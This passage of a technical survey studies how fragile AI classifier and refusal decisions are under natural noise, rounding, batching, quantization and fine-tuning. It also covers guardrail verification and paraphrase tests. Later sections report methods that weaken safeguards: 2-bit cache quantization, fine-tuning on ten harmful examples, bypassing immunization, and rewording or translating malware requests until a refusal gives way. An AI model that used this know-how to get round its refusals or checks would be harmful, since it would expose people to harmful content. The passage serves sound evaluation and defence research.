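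Suppose the model uses age, which the company knows almost exactly, and an estimate of future income. In suitable units, the standard errors are 0.1 for age and 1 for income. The decision on Anna's application would flip if her age changed by 1, and the decision on Ben's would flip if his income estimate changed by 2. Ben's decision is more likely to flip, even though he is twice as far from the boundary. His flips with probability 2.3 percent, whereas Anna's flips only if the error in her age reaches ten standard deviations, which practically never happens.

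In high dimensions the effect can be much larger. For example, a grey image with 4,096 pixels might lie at distance 1 from a flat boundary, under varying light that brightens or darkens all pixels together with a standard deviation of 0.05. A shift of 0.05 in every pixel has length $0.05\times64=3.2$. The decision flips with probability $\Phi(-1/3.2)$, or 38 percent, if uniform brightening is the shortest way to the boundary, and with probability zero if the boundary runs parallel to that direction. Independent noise with the same standard deviation in each pixel has about the same length, but it flips the decision only if its component toward the boundary reaches 20 standard deviations.

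A single formula covers these cases. Let $u$ be the unit vector that points at a flat boundary at distance $d$, and let $S$ be the covariance matrix of the natural changes, which records how much each coordinate varies and which ones vary together. If the changes are Gaussian with mean zero, then

$$\Pr(\text{flip})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sqrt{u^{\top}S\,u}}\right).$$

The formula also suggests rescaling the space so that natural changes are equally large in every direction. The new distance to a flat boundary then determines the flip probability exactly. In the insurance example, Anna's rescaled distance is 10 and Ben's is 2. The argument against distance is therefore strongest when the norm is unsuitable, although no single distance is enough to determine the flip probability for a curved boundary.

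Scher and Trügler use a probability instead of a distance. For each input, they model the changes that could plausibly occur, sample from that model and count how often the decision flips. The method does not require access to the classifier's internals, but they recommend it only for inputs with few dimensions. One of the models they test predicts fog at an airport. For a chatbot, the difficult step would be modelling the natural changes. Typing errors are easy to imitate, but people rephrase questions in ways that no one has described with a probability distribution.

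### From one input to many

An operator needs to know what share of all inputs have fragile decisions, as well as how fragile a single decision is. Numerical analysts measure volumes to find what share of problems are ill-conditioned. The ill-posed problems form a surface in the space of all problems, and problems with large condition numbers fill a thin layer around it. The probability that a random problem is ill-conditioned is the probability that it falls in this layer.

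Demmel (1988), in *The probability that a numerical analysis problem is difficult*, used this approach for matrix inversion, eigenvalues and the zeros of polynomials. He showed that their ill-posed sets share an algebraic and geometric structure, which let him compute the distribution of a random problem's distance to the set, and from that the distribution of the condition number. For example, the Condition Number Theorem states that a matrix $A$ has a condition number above $t$ exactly when its distance to the nearest singular matrix is below $\|A\|/t$.

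For decisions no theorem is needed for this translation, since the condition number is defined by distance. Take two-dimensional inputs spread evenly over a disc, and let the boundary be a straight line through its centre. The inputs with a condition number above $t$ form two narrow wedges along the line, and their share is

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac1t\approx\frac{0.64}{t}.$$

About 0.64 percent of inputs have a condition number above 100, and half as many have one above 200. Most boundaries follow the same pattern, because halving the thickness of a thin layer around a surface halves the layer's volume. The factor in front of $1/t$ depends on how much boundary there is, because a boundary that winds back and forth through the disc has a larger layer around it.

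This share also depends on the dimension. For a flat boundary through the centre of 4,096-dimensional inputs, it is about $51/t$ for large $t$, and the median condition number is 95. Even a linear classifier is therefore fragile for typical random inputs, since a random input vector is usually almost parallel to the boundary.

Lezeau and Lotz need a limit on how complicated a neural network's boundary can be in order to bound the size of the layer around it. They find one for Pfaffian functions, which satisfy certain chains of polynomial differential equations. Polynomials, the exponential function and many smooth activation functions, including the sigmoid and tanh, are Pfaffian. A theorem by Askold Khovanskii limits how many isolated solutions a system of Pfaffian equations can have, which limits how often the boundary can turn back on itself.

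Their main result concerns the local condition number $C_p(x)$, which measures the input's size from a chosen centre $p$. If the inputs are uniform in a ball around $p$, then

$$\Pr\{C_p(X)>t\}\le\frac{K}{t}$$

for large $t$ and some constant $K$, which depends on the number of labels, the input dimension and the network's architecture. The same bound holds for Gaussian inputs centred at $p$, because a Gaussian distribution is a mixture of uniform distributions on balls of different sizes. The radius of the ball and the width of the Gaussian make no difference.

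The theorem also requires the scores to be Pfaffian, which excludes ReLU networks because a ReLU has a corner at zero. The regularity condition from the definition of the decision condition number must hold too, including at ties between losing labels.

### How large the constant is

For a network with $h$ hidden sigmoid units, $K$ contains the factor $2^{h(h-1)/2}$. With 100 hidden units, that is $2^{4950}$, or about $10^{1490}$. The bound is on a probability, which is never above 1, so it is informative only for condition numbers larger than this. No decision that a computer can represent in ordinary arithmetic has a condition number that large.

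The bound is weak even for tiny networks. For a network with two input coordinates, two labels and one hidden layer of two units, the bound falls below 1 only when $t$ exceeds about 290. With five hidden units, the threshold is about 32 million. These thresholds reflect the worst case over every network with the same architecture, and the general theorem behind them may overestimate that worst case, so they do not show that the networks are fragile.

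Lezeau and Lotz prove a much better bound for networks with one hidden layer of $w$ sigmoid units, if the first-layer weights are rational numbers. For $m$ labels and $n$ input coordinates,

$$\Pr\{C_p(X)>t\}\le\binom m2\,H(n,L)\,\frac{w^n}{t}.$$

Here $L$ is the size of the largest first-layer weight after we multiply all the first-layer weights by a common denominator, and $H(n,L)$ is an explicit constant. The other weights can be any real numbers. The improvement comes from a substitution that turns the network's equations into polynomial equations, whose solutions are easier to count.

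For a network with 100 hidden units, two input coordinates, two labels and first-layer weights of −1, 0 or 1, the general bound is informative only for condition numbers above about $10^{1568}$. A sharper form of the new bound is informative above about 800,000, and it implies that at most 2.1 percent of inputs have a condition number above 10 million. This is far better, but an evaluator would want to know about condition numbers of 100 or 1,000, where neither bound is informative.

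The bound is polynomial in the width only if the input dimension is fixed. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 coordinates and a network with 100 hidden units, $w^n$ is $10^{6144}$. Lezeau and Lotz conjecture that a similar polynomial bound on the boundary's complexity holds for deeper networks, but that bound would depend on the input dimension in the same way.

Even with a small constant, the probability might not describe real prompts and photographs, which are neither uniform nor Gaussian. Nearly every point in a ball of 3,072-dimensional images looks like random static, and a classifier may treat static very differently from photographs. Lezeau and Lotz's bound allows $p$ to be a real input and $X$ a noisy copy of it, but the probability then describes only the noisy copies. The mismatch is complete for text, because the embeddings of all possible prompts are isolated points with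 no volume. The layer around the boundary could therefore be extremely thin and still contain every prompt that users send.

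## Rounding errors, quantization and changes to the weights

A model's safety verdict on a prompt can change unintentionally, because running the model on a different chip, at a lower precision or in a batch with other users' requests alters the rounding errors. Turing introduced condition numbers to study such errors, so this use of the decision condition number is the closest to the theory's origin.

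### When rounding cannot change the verdict

Recall that a computed verdict on $x$ is right if it is the exact verdict on some input $\hat x$ within a relative distance $\eta$ of $x$, and this backward error satisfies

$$\eta<\frac{1}{C(x)}.$$

If the condition holds on two different chips, both give the exact verdict and so they agree.

The size of $\eta$ depends on the number format and on how much errors grow during the calculation. The unit roundoff $u$ is the largest relative error from rounding a single number. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, keeps eight significant binary digits, so $u=2^{-8}$, or about 0.4 percent. If errors grow by a factor of 10, then $\eta=10u$ and the rule applies to condition numbers below $1/(10u)$.

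| Format | Unit roundoff | The rule covers condition numbers below |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | $2^{-8}$ | 26 |
| float16 | $2^{-11}$ | 205 |
| 32-bit | $2^{-24}$ | 1.7 million |

The linear probe with condition number 1.25 is safe in all three formats. The median condition number was 95 for random inputs with 4,096 coordinates and a flat boundary through the centre. The rule covers an input with that condition number in float16 but not in bfloat16.

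An input that the rule does not cover may still get the right verdict. At condition number 95, a backward error of 3.9 percent is 3.7 times the boundary distance. But if the error points in a random direction, its component towards the boundary is typically only 1/64 of its length, or 6 percent of the boundary distance. Rounding errors are not really random, but as Lotz and Noferini argued, there is rarely a reason for them to point in the worst direction.

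### Moving the errors into the weights

The rule assumes that an input $\hat x$ exists, but for a neural network it may not. Cucker notes that backward error analysis is not always possible, and a simple example shows why. Suppose a filter blocks an input $x$ whenever $x^2+1-0.999$ is positive. In exact arithmetic it blocks every input. Bfloat16 has no number between about 0.996 and 1, so it rounds 0.999 to 1. The computed score at $x=0$ is then zero, and the filter allows the input. The exact filter never allows an input, so this error is not equivalent to any change in the input. The decision condition number doesn't reveal the problem, because it is zero when the exact filter has no ties.

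However, a slightly different filter, with 1 in place of 0.999, would give the same wrong verdict without any rounding. Rounding errors in a whole network can also be treated as small changes to its weights. If two units both compute $3x$ and rounding turns the results at $x=1$ into 3.01 and 2.99, no single input would produce both results, but changing the units' weights to 3.01 and 2.99 would.

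*Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2025) proves this as a theorem. A unit with $n$ inputs adds up $n$ products of a weight and an input. Each product goes through one multiplication and up to $n-1$ additions, and rounding in each operation multiplies it by a factor between $1-u$ and $1+u$. We can move the combined factor into the weight, which changes the weight by a relative amount of at most $nu/(1-nu)$.

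The activation function adds its own error, of relative size up to $\ell u$ for a small constant $\ell$. To move this error back to the function's input, we divide it by the function's condition number $\kappa$. For small errors, the computed output is therefore the exact output of a network in which each weight has changed by a relative amount of at most about

$$\left(n+\frac{\ell}{\kappa}\right)u.$$

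The second term can dominate. For example, tanh is nearly flat at 5, where its condition number is about 0.0009. Beuzeville and colleagues found that $\ell=2$ for tanh, so $\ell/\kappa$ is about 2,200 at that point, more than four times the first term for a layer with 500 inputs. They therefore recommend computing activation functions in higher precision where they are flat.

The first term assumes that all the rounding errors push in the same direction. If each error averages zero regardless of the earlier ones, $\lambda\sqrt n$ can replace $n$, where a larger $\lambda$ makes the bound more likely to hold. If the weights are also random with mean zero, a constant of around 2.5 can replace $n$. For 500 inputs, the three values are 500, $22\lambda$ and around 2.5.

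In large layers, this difference determines whether the analysis is useful. The worst-case bound requires $nu<1$, but with 4,096 inputs and pure bfloat16 arithmetic, $nu$ is 16. AI chips usually do the additions in 32-bit arithmetic, which lowers $nu$ to about 0.0002.

Beuzeville and colleagues tested the bounds on two small networks that classify pictures of clothing with about 90 percent accuracy. Throughout training, they compared 32-bit results with 64-bit ones on ten test images. The worst-case bound was far above the measured errors, the square-root bound was still somewhat too high, and the constant bound came closest. A network with convolutional layers had a backward error about ten times smaller than that of a fully connected one, but their output errors were similar, so the convolutional network's condition number was about ten times larger.

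These tests used the square-root bound with $\lambda=1$, where the theorem gives no guarantee because its formula for the probability is negative. $\lambda$ must be about 6.2 for the bound to hold with 99 percent probability for all 897,000 weights of the fully connected network.

### The distance to a model that decides otherwise

These bounds limit how far rounding effectively moves the weights. To learn whether that is far enough to change a verdict, we need a distance in weight space. Write $g(W,x)$ for the score minus its threshold in a model with weights $W$, and let

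$$d_W(x)=\min\{\epsilon:\ g(W+\Delta W,\,x)=0,\ |\Delta W|\le\epsilon|W|\}.$$

The last condition means that no weight changes by more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of its own value. The earlier rule for the input also applies to the weights, so the computed verdict is right if rounding is equivalent to a relative change in the weights smaller than $d_W(x)$.

For a linear probe, counting the offset $b$ as a weight,

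$$d_W(x)=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\sum_i|w_ix_i|+|b|}.$$

The earlier probe, with $w=(3,4)$, $b=-5$ and $x=(3,4)$, has a distance of $20/(9+16+5)$, or two thirds. If the terms added up to 1 instead of 20 but their absolute values still added up to 30, the distance would be 3.3 percent, and a bfloat16 calculation with a backward error of 3.9 percent could return the wrong verdict. A verdict is therefore vulnerable to rounding when large positive and negative terms nearly cancel.

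Another advantage of measuring each weight's change relative to its own size is that $d_W(x)$ doesn't change when we rescale a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights in a way that keeps every output the same. The same rescaling can change the Euclidean distance between two models.

### How often batching changes a token

Servers usually process several requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which a chip adds numbers. In bfloat16, $(256+1)+1$ is 256, because 257 rounds to 256, but $256+(1+1)$ is 258. Even at temperature zero, a language model can therefore choose a different token for the same prompt when other requests share the batch.

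If no token's score changes by more than $\epsilon$, the highest-scoring token can be overtaken only if its margin is at most about $2\epsilon$, because its score may fall by $\epsilon$ while a rival's rises by $\epsilon$. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) use this bound in *MarginGate* to decide which tokens to check. They found that batching changed the chosen token at 0.3 to 1.3 percent of steps across five models and three sets of mathematics and programming problems.

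In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured the effect of precision. They ran a model with half a billion parameters on the same text, alone and in batches of 32, and compared its choices at 32,640 steps.

| Format | Typical change in margin | Changed tokens | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.00001 | 0 | 0% |
| float16 | 0.011 | 45 | 0.14% |
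| bfloat16 | 0.084 | 320 | 0.98% |

The typical change in margin is eight times larger in bfloat16 than in float16, as expected from a format with three fewer binary digits of precision. In another float16 run, all 62 changed tokens had margins below 0.05. Only 4.3 percent of steps had margins that small, and the token changed in less than 5 percent of those steps.

Some flips don't look like near-ties. Chu and colleagues found that about 10 percent of flips in a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 involved a token outside the 50 highest-scoring ones. Their method recomputes a step in a fixed order whenever its margin is below a threshold. Making whole replies reproducible required recomputing 19 percent of the steps for Llama 3.1 8B and 50 percent for the distilled model.

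Small flip rates add up over a long reply. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty gave a fine-tuned model 256 mathematics problems, about 0.65 percent of its token choices flipped. If flips were independent, that rate would alter 54 percent of replies at the average length of 119 tokens, close to the observed 53.8 percent. Training the model to widen its small margins lowered the share of altered replies to 38.1 percent, but accuracy fell from 35.9 to 33.1 percent. The remaining flips occurred at similar margins to before, because the training did not reduce the chip's rounding errors.

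The results also depend on batch size and text length, which evaluators rarely report. For texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 changed the margin at more than half of the steps, while batches of 32 never changed it. At 512 tokens, none of the three batch sizes changed the margin, so an evaluator who tested only that length would wrongly conclude that batching doesn't affect it.

### How often batching changes a refusal

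Most changed tokens alter only the wording of a reply. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured how often batching changes the verdict. In a first study of three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, an automatic scorer found changed verdicts on 0.51 percent of safety prompts, compared with 0.14 percent of knowledge and reasoning questions. But one reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real. Most of the others were refusals in different words. This lowers the estimate to about 0.16 percent.

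A larger study of 15 models found rates from 0 to 2.39 percent and no sign that safety verdicts are generally more fragile than other answers. It relied on automatic scoring, so these rates may also be too high. Changes from answering to refusing were about twice as common as the reverse (159 against 81). The best predictor of a model's rate was how often batching changed its output at all (correlation 0.91).

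Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose verdicts had appeared to change, to test whether the order of additions was responsible. Twenty-two verdicts changed again with standard software, but none changed with routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. These routines make the verdict reproducible, but it can still differ from the one exact arithmetic would give, because adding in a fixed order still produces rounding errors.

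Kadadekar did not measure margins, so it is unclear whether the changed refusals were near-ties, though the token experiments make this likely. An evaluator could check by recording the margin at the first token where the two replies differ.

### Quantization

Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory, and it causes much larger errors than batching. With evenly spaced levels, rounding moves a number by up to 1/510 of the range at 8 bits, 1/30 at 4 bits, 1/14 at 3 bits and 1/6 at 2 bits.

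*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) applies this to the key–value cache, where a language model stores vectors it has computed for earlier tokens. The test used 320 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The table shows the share of a model's original refusals that turned into compliance.

| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.9% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 91.8% |
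| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4% | 5.3% | 12.0% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 3.0% | 13.3% | 56.6% | 86.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.1% | 20.2% | 24.6% | 82.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.0% | 15.8% | 33.3% | 95.8% |

The models differ greatly at 3 bits, where Gemma keeps nearly all its refusals and DeepSeek loses more than half. At 2 bits, all five models lose most of their refusals. Some of the responses that replace them may be nonsense rather than useful answers to the harmful requests, because the rounding errors are so large.

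A model's overall refusal rate can hide these changes. At 3 bits, Llama complied with about 25 of the 209 prompts it had originally refused, but it also refused about 61 that it used to answer. Its refusal rate therefore rose from 65.3 to 76.6 percent, which made the model look safer. An evaluator has to compare verdicts prompt by prompt to see the changes in both directions.

### Certificates that allow for rounding

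*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) showed that rounding can invalidate a certificate proved in exact arithmetic. The remedy is to calculate the certified radius with intervals instead of single numbers. After every operation, the program rounds the lower end of the interval down and the upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact value. The lower end of the final interval is used as the certified radius.

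Suppose a linear probe with weights $(1,1)$ gives an input a score of 2, so the input's distance to the boundary is $2/\sqrt2\approx1.414$. A computer that keeps three significant digits rounds $\sqrt2$ to 1.41 and $2/1.41$ to 1.42, which is too large. With interval arithmetic, $\sqrt2$ lies between 1.41 and 1.42, and the quotient lies between 1.40 and 1.42. The program reports 1.40, which is slightly too small but a valid lower bound on the distance.

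Subtracting a small constant from every radius is simpler but not safe, because the error depends on the data and the number of operations. Jin and colleagues prove that the interval method is sound if every step of the calculation has a sound interval version.

The same care applies to Lipschitz constants, which have to be rounded up. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a network with tiny weights for which an ordinary certifier calculated a Lipschitz constant of zero, which would mean that no change to the input could flip the decision. The paper's verified certifier returned a safe bound of about $7\times10^{-12}$.

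Even a correctly rounded certificate usually describes the network in exact arithmetic, so it may not hold for the deployed network, which makes its own rounding errors. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that none of the leading verifiers they know of guarantees anything about the deployed network.

With a Lipschitz constant $L$ we can work out the correction. Suppose rounding changes the score by at most $e$ at every input, and write $\hat g(x)$ for the computed score minus its threshold. The exact score may be $e$ closer to the threshold than $\hat g(x)$ suggests, and rounding at the altered input may take away another $e$. The deployed verdict therefore cannot flip within a radius of

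$$\frac{|\hat g(x)|-2e}{L}.$$

If the margin is 0.34 and $e$ is 0.01, the radius shrinks by about 6 percent. It is harder to find an $e$ that is valid for every nearby input and every order of operations the chip might use. Szász and colleagues argue that proving guarantees for deployed networks takes much more computation than proving them for networks that use exact arithmetic.

### How little fine-tuning removes refusals

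Rounding makes small changes to the weights without any aim, but someone who fine-tunes a model can change them deliberately to make it comply with harmful requests. The relevant distance is then the smallest $\|\Delta W\|$ that lowers the refusal rate on a set of such requests below a chosen level. Any fine-tuning run that achieves this gives an upper bound, which is the distance between the old weights and the new ones.

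Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals with very little data. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on only ten harmful examples, and its refusals deteriorated rapidly. As training went on, harmful prompts activated the model's refusal directions less strongly, and the directions also shifted.

The number of training examples does not measure how far the weights move, since many training steps on ten examples can move them a long way. Weight distance can also fail to reflect the danger. Both fine-tuning methods tested weakened refusals, but one of them leaves every original weight unchanged, so its weight distance is zero. It trains small additional modules that edit the model's activations instead.

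Asif and Amiri's defence penalizes edits along the refusal directions during fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models resisted attacks about as well as the originals while still learning their new tasks. This helps companies that want to keep the refusals, but someone who wants to remove them can leave out the penalty.

### Making harmful fine-tuning slow

Model immunization tries to prepare a model before its release so that harmful fine-tuning is slow, whoever does it. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, study an attacker who takes a released model's features and trains a linear classifier on them for a harmful task. The speed of this training depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If $\kappa$ is its matrix condition number, $w_t$ the classifier's weights after $t$ steps of gradient descent and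 $w^*$ the best weights, then

$$\|w_t-w^*\|^2\le\left(1-\frac1\kappa\right)^t\|w_0-w^*\|^2.$$

This bound guarantees a thousandfold reduction in the squared error after 66 steps for $\kappa=10$ and after about 6,900 for $\kappa=1{,}000$. The defender therefore wants a large condition number for the harmful task and a small one for legitimate tasks.

The data determine whether a change to the features can raise the condition number for a harmful task without also raising it for a legitimate one. Suppose the Hessian is $\mathrm{diag}(100,1)$ for the harmful task and $\mathrm{diag}(1,100)$ for the legitimate one, so both condition numbers are 100. Dividing the second feature by 10 divides the second entry of each matrix by 100. The harmful Hessian becomes $\mathrm{diag}(100,\,0.01)$, with condition number 10,000, and the legitimate one becomes $\mathrm{diag}(1,1)$, with condition number 1.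 If the two tasks started with the same Hessian, any change to the features would affect both equally.

Zheng and colleagues add two penalties to the training loss, one to raise the condition number of the harmful task and one to lower that of the legitimate task. They first tried this on house data, treating sale price prediction as the "harmful" task and plot size prediction as the legitimate one. The condition number rose 19-fold for sale price and fell to about a twentieth of its original value for plot size. The method also worked for all 90 pairs of tasks that involved recognizing handwritten digits.

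They then immunized two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, again with harmless stand-ins for the harmful task. One stand-in was identifying car models (Cars), and the other was guessing the country where a photograph was taken (Country211).

| Network | Stand-in task | Its condition number, multiplied by | ImageNet condition number, multiplied by | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Cars | 2.4 | 0.70 | 68.2% → 62.4% |
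| ResNet18 | Country211 | 3.3 | 0.40 | 68.2% → 65.0% |
| Vision transformer | Cars | 7.9 | 0.32 | 81.8% → 82.8% |
| Vision transformer | Country211 | 20.9 | 0.70 | 81.8% → 83.2% |

On the car task, classifiers trained on the immunized features learned more slowly than those trained on features from any rival method. The vision transformer became slightly more accurate on ImageNet, while ResNet18 lost 3 to 6 percentage points.

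These increases are a modest obstacle, since an eightfold rise in the condition number raises the bound on training steps roughly eightfold, and training a linear classifier takes little compute. The bound also assumes plain gradient descent, and an attacker can avoid most of the delay by rescaling the features first or solving the linear problem directly. In the linear theory, immunization does not make the best classifier for the harmful task any worse, provided the map from inputs to features is invertible.

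These experiments also differ greatly from an attack on a chatbot's refusals. The attacker in the experiments trains only a final linear layer, whereas someone with a chatbot's weights can change all of them. The Hessian then varies during training, so a condition number measured at the start may not predict how long it takes to remove the refusals.

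## What has been measured on guardrails and refusals

Hardly anyone has measured a boundary distance for a real guardrail or refusal, apart from the smoothing certificates for spam filters and image guards. Most studies report how often a verdict changes when someone rewords a text or repeats a request. A changed verdict gives an upper bound on the distance if we know how much the input changed, but the studies rarely report that.

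### A proof about the last layer

A guardrail classifier is a separate model that checks a chatbot's messages for harmful content. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, trained three of them, starting from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They then tried to prove that each classifier catches a whole region of toxic content. Each one turns a text into a vector $x$, its last hidden activation, and computes a score between 0 and 1:

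$$f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}.$$

The classifier flags the text if the score is above a threshold $\tau$. Kezins and colleagues verified only this final step, which is a linear probe and can be checked exactly with almost no computation. Current verifiers cannot produce a proof about the whole transformer.

To define the region, they ran 10,000 toxic examples through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting vectors, with its sides along the directions in which the vectors vary most. Let $l_i$ and $u_i$ be the limits of the box in coordinate $i$. The score rises with $w\cdot x+b$, so the lowest score in the box occurs where that sum is smallest, and we can minimize each coordinate separately:

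$$z_{\min}=b+\sum_i\min(w_il_i,\;w_iu_i).$$

If the score at this worst corner is above $\tau$, the classifier flags every point in the box.

No classifier passed in any configuration that Kezins and colleagues tested. They tried one large box and several smaller boxes around clusters of examples. They repeated each test with two thresholds, one that balanced misses against false alarms and one low enough to catch all 100 toxic examples in a test set.

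They also fitted a probability distribution to the vectors, made up of one to three Gaussians, and calculated how much of it lies above the threshold. For a single Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $S$, this share is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu+b-\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}}{\sqrt{w^{\top}S\,w}}\right).$$

The table gives the results at the balanced threshold.

| Classifier | Threshold | Toxic test examples caught | Share of fitted distribution above threshold | Lowest score among the 10,000 examples |
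|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 of 100 | 55% | 0.070 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 of 100 | 90% | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 100 of 100 | 80% | 0.003 |

For BERT they used one Gaussian, so a share of 55 percent means the average toxic example lies only 0.13 standard deviations above the threshold. We would need the length of $w$, which they do not report, to convert this into a distance from the boundary. With that length, the linear formula would give the exact distance in activation space for each of the 10,000 examples.

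The shares do not match the test results. Llama caught every toxic test example but has a share of 80 percent, and BERT caught 86 percent but has a share of 55 percent. The test results are somewhat inflated, because Kezins and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same examples. But the shares also depend on how well a Gaussian fits, and for Llama the fit ignored all correlations between coordinates. At the lower threshold of 0.13, BERT's share rises to 100 percent, although at least one known toxic example scores 0.070. Counting how many of the 10,000 examples score above the threshold would be simpler and more reliable.

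### What a failed box means

A box can fail even if the classifier catches every example inside it. With $w=(1,3)$, $b=4$ and a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags a text when $w\cdot x+b$ is positive. Four toxic examples at $(3,0)$, $(-3,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ give sums of 7, 1, 7 and 1, so the classifier catches them all. The box around them fails because the sum at its corner $(-3,-1)$ is −2, but none of the examples is at that corner, and perhaps no text can produce it.

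With more coordinates, the worst corner becomes much more extreme. Suppose the vectors have 768 independent, normally distributed coordinates with equal weights. Among ten thousand examples, the most extreme value in each coordinate is about 3.9 standard deviations from the mean. The worst corner combines the worst values of all 768 coordinates, so its sum is more than 100 standard deviations below the average example's. Real weights are less even, which makes the corner less extreme, but such a box will still fail for almost any classifier, good or bad.

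The box can also be too small. For Llama, a box built from 9,900 toxic examples contained only 23 percent of new ones, so even if the box had passed, the proof would not have covered most new toxic texts. The number of coordinates explains much of this result, though Kezins and colleagues conclude that the larger model spreads harmful content over a wide region. In any one coordinate, a new example falls outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones with probability 2/9,901, so with 4,096 independent coordinates it would stay inside all the ranges only 44 percent of the time.

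Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can turn a failing corner back into text. To show that the box's shape alone doesn't explain the failures, they scored the original 10,000 examples and found some far below both thresholds (last column of the table). These misses appear to be real, but they make the proof unnecessary for the single box, because a box that contains a known miss has to fail, and scoring the examples one by one finds the miss directly.

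The smaller boxes are harder to interpret. The clustering method can leave outliers out of every box, so the boxes may not contain the known misses, and the failures may come from the boxes' empty corners. Some of the misses are also debatable. In one of the two that Kezins and colleagues print, the user's message is a list of sexist remarks but the reply is innocuous, so the right verdict depends on whether the classifier is supposed to judge the message or the reply.

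### Paraphrases and guard models

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six open guard models that rate how safe a chatbot's reply is. A small language model paraphrased each reply and discarded paraphrases it judged to have changed the meaning. In one case, a guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, it rated the first refusal safe and the second unsafe.

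The table shows how many replies had at least one paraphrase on the other side of the threshold. The ranges cover the six models.

| Safety score of the original reply | Replies with a changed verdict |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 (confidently unsafe) | 36–75% |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 24–83% |
| 0.75 to 1 (confidently safe) | 0.06–0.8% |

Confidently unsafe verdicts were often about as fragile as uncertain ones, so a large margin did not mean a large distance to the boundary. The exact rates are less certain, because Pinneri and Louizos do not give the number of replies in each group. Some changes in verdict may also be correct, because 36 percent of the pairs accepted by the paraphrase filter were not close in meaning according to human ratings, or 17 percent at a stricter setting.

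Each changed verdict shows that the boundary is at most one paraphrase away. We cannot convert this distance into a number of edits, because the study does not record how much text each paraphrase changed.

Another of their experiments shows that the margin, a score's distance from 0.5, is a poor measure of how fragile a verdict is. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by a constant, so no score crosses 0.5 and no verdict changes. For the ShieldGemma guard models, it lowered the flip rate in the middle group, replies with scores between 0.25 and 0.75, from about 50 to 3 percent. The paraphrases flipped exactly the same verdicts as before, but scaling had changed which replies were in that group.

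Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give all paraphrases of a reply the same score. Using the average score as the target pushed the models towards calling everything safe, which lowered both the flip rate and the accuracy. A more cautious target lowered the average flip rate by 45 to 81 percent and raised accuracy by one to three percentage points for five of the six models. The gains did not fully carry over to unfamiliar styles such as legal language and pirate talk, where three models' confident "safe" verdicts became more fragile.

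After this training, the smaller ShieldGemma model had the lowest average flip rate, 6.5 percent, but it agreed with human safety labels only 49 percent of the time, so most of its stability was of little use.

### Rewording a request

Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, looked for the refusal boundary around individual requests. He started with 66 requests that GPT-4.1 had refused and 65 that GPT-4o had refused, all related to malicious software. He reworded each one 25 times and classified each of the 3,274 replies by hand as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

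| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings that the model did not refuse | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Original requests with at least one such rewording | 31.8% | 27.7% |
| Refusal boundary entropy, in bits | 0.346 | 0.293 |

For 32 percent of the original requests, at least one rewording got past GPT-4.1. If every rewording had the same 5.3 percent chance of success, that figure would have been 74 percent, so some requests lie much closer to the refusal boundary than others. The type of content mattered more than the style of rewording. GPT-4.1 refused 76 percent of the rewordings that asked for ransomware-related text and all of those that asked for malware code.

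So for about a third of the requests, the boundary is at most one rewording away. For the rest, 25 refusals out of 25 are weak evidence, because the true success rate could still be as high as 11 percent (at 95 percent confidence).

Refusal boundary entropy summarizes how mixed the replies are. If $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the shares of refusals, partial answers and full answers, it is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2p_k.$$

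Entropy is zero when all replies fall in one category and at most 1.58 bits. It has a serious flaw as a safety measure because it ignores which category is most common. A request with 24 refusals and one full answer has the same entropy, 0.24 bits, as a request with one refusal and 24 full answers. The values in the table pool all requests, so they contain no more information than the overall rates. The median entropy for individual requests was zero for both models.

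Heverin ran each rewording once, so some of the changed verdicts may be due to random sampling. Some rewordings also asked for a more general answer, which might deserve a different verdict.

Translation is a more drastic kind of rewording. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9 percent of harmful prompts in ten languages that are common on the web, but 43.9 percent in six that are rare there.

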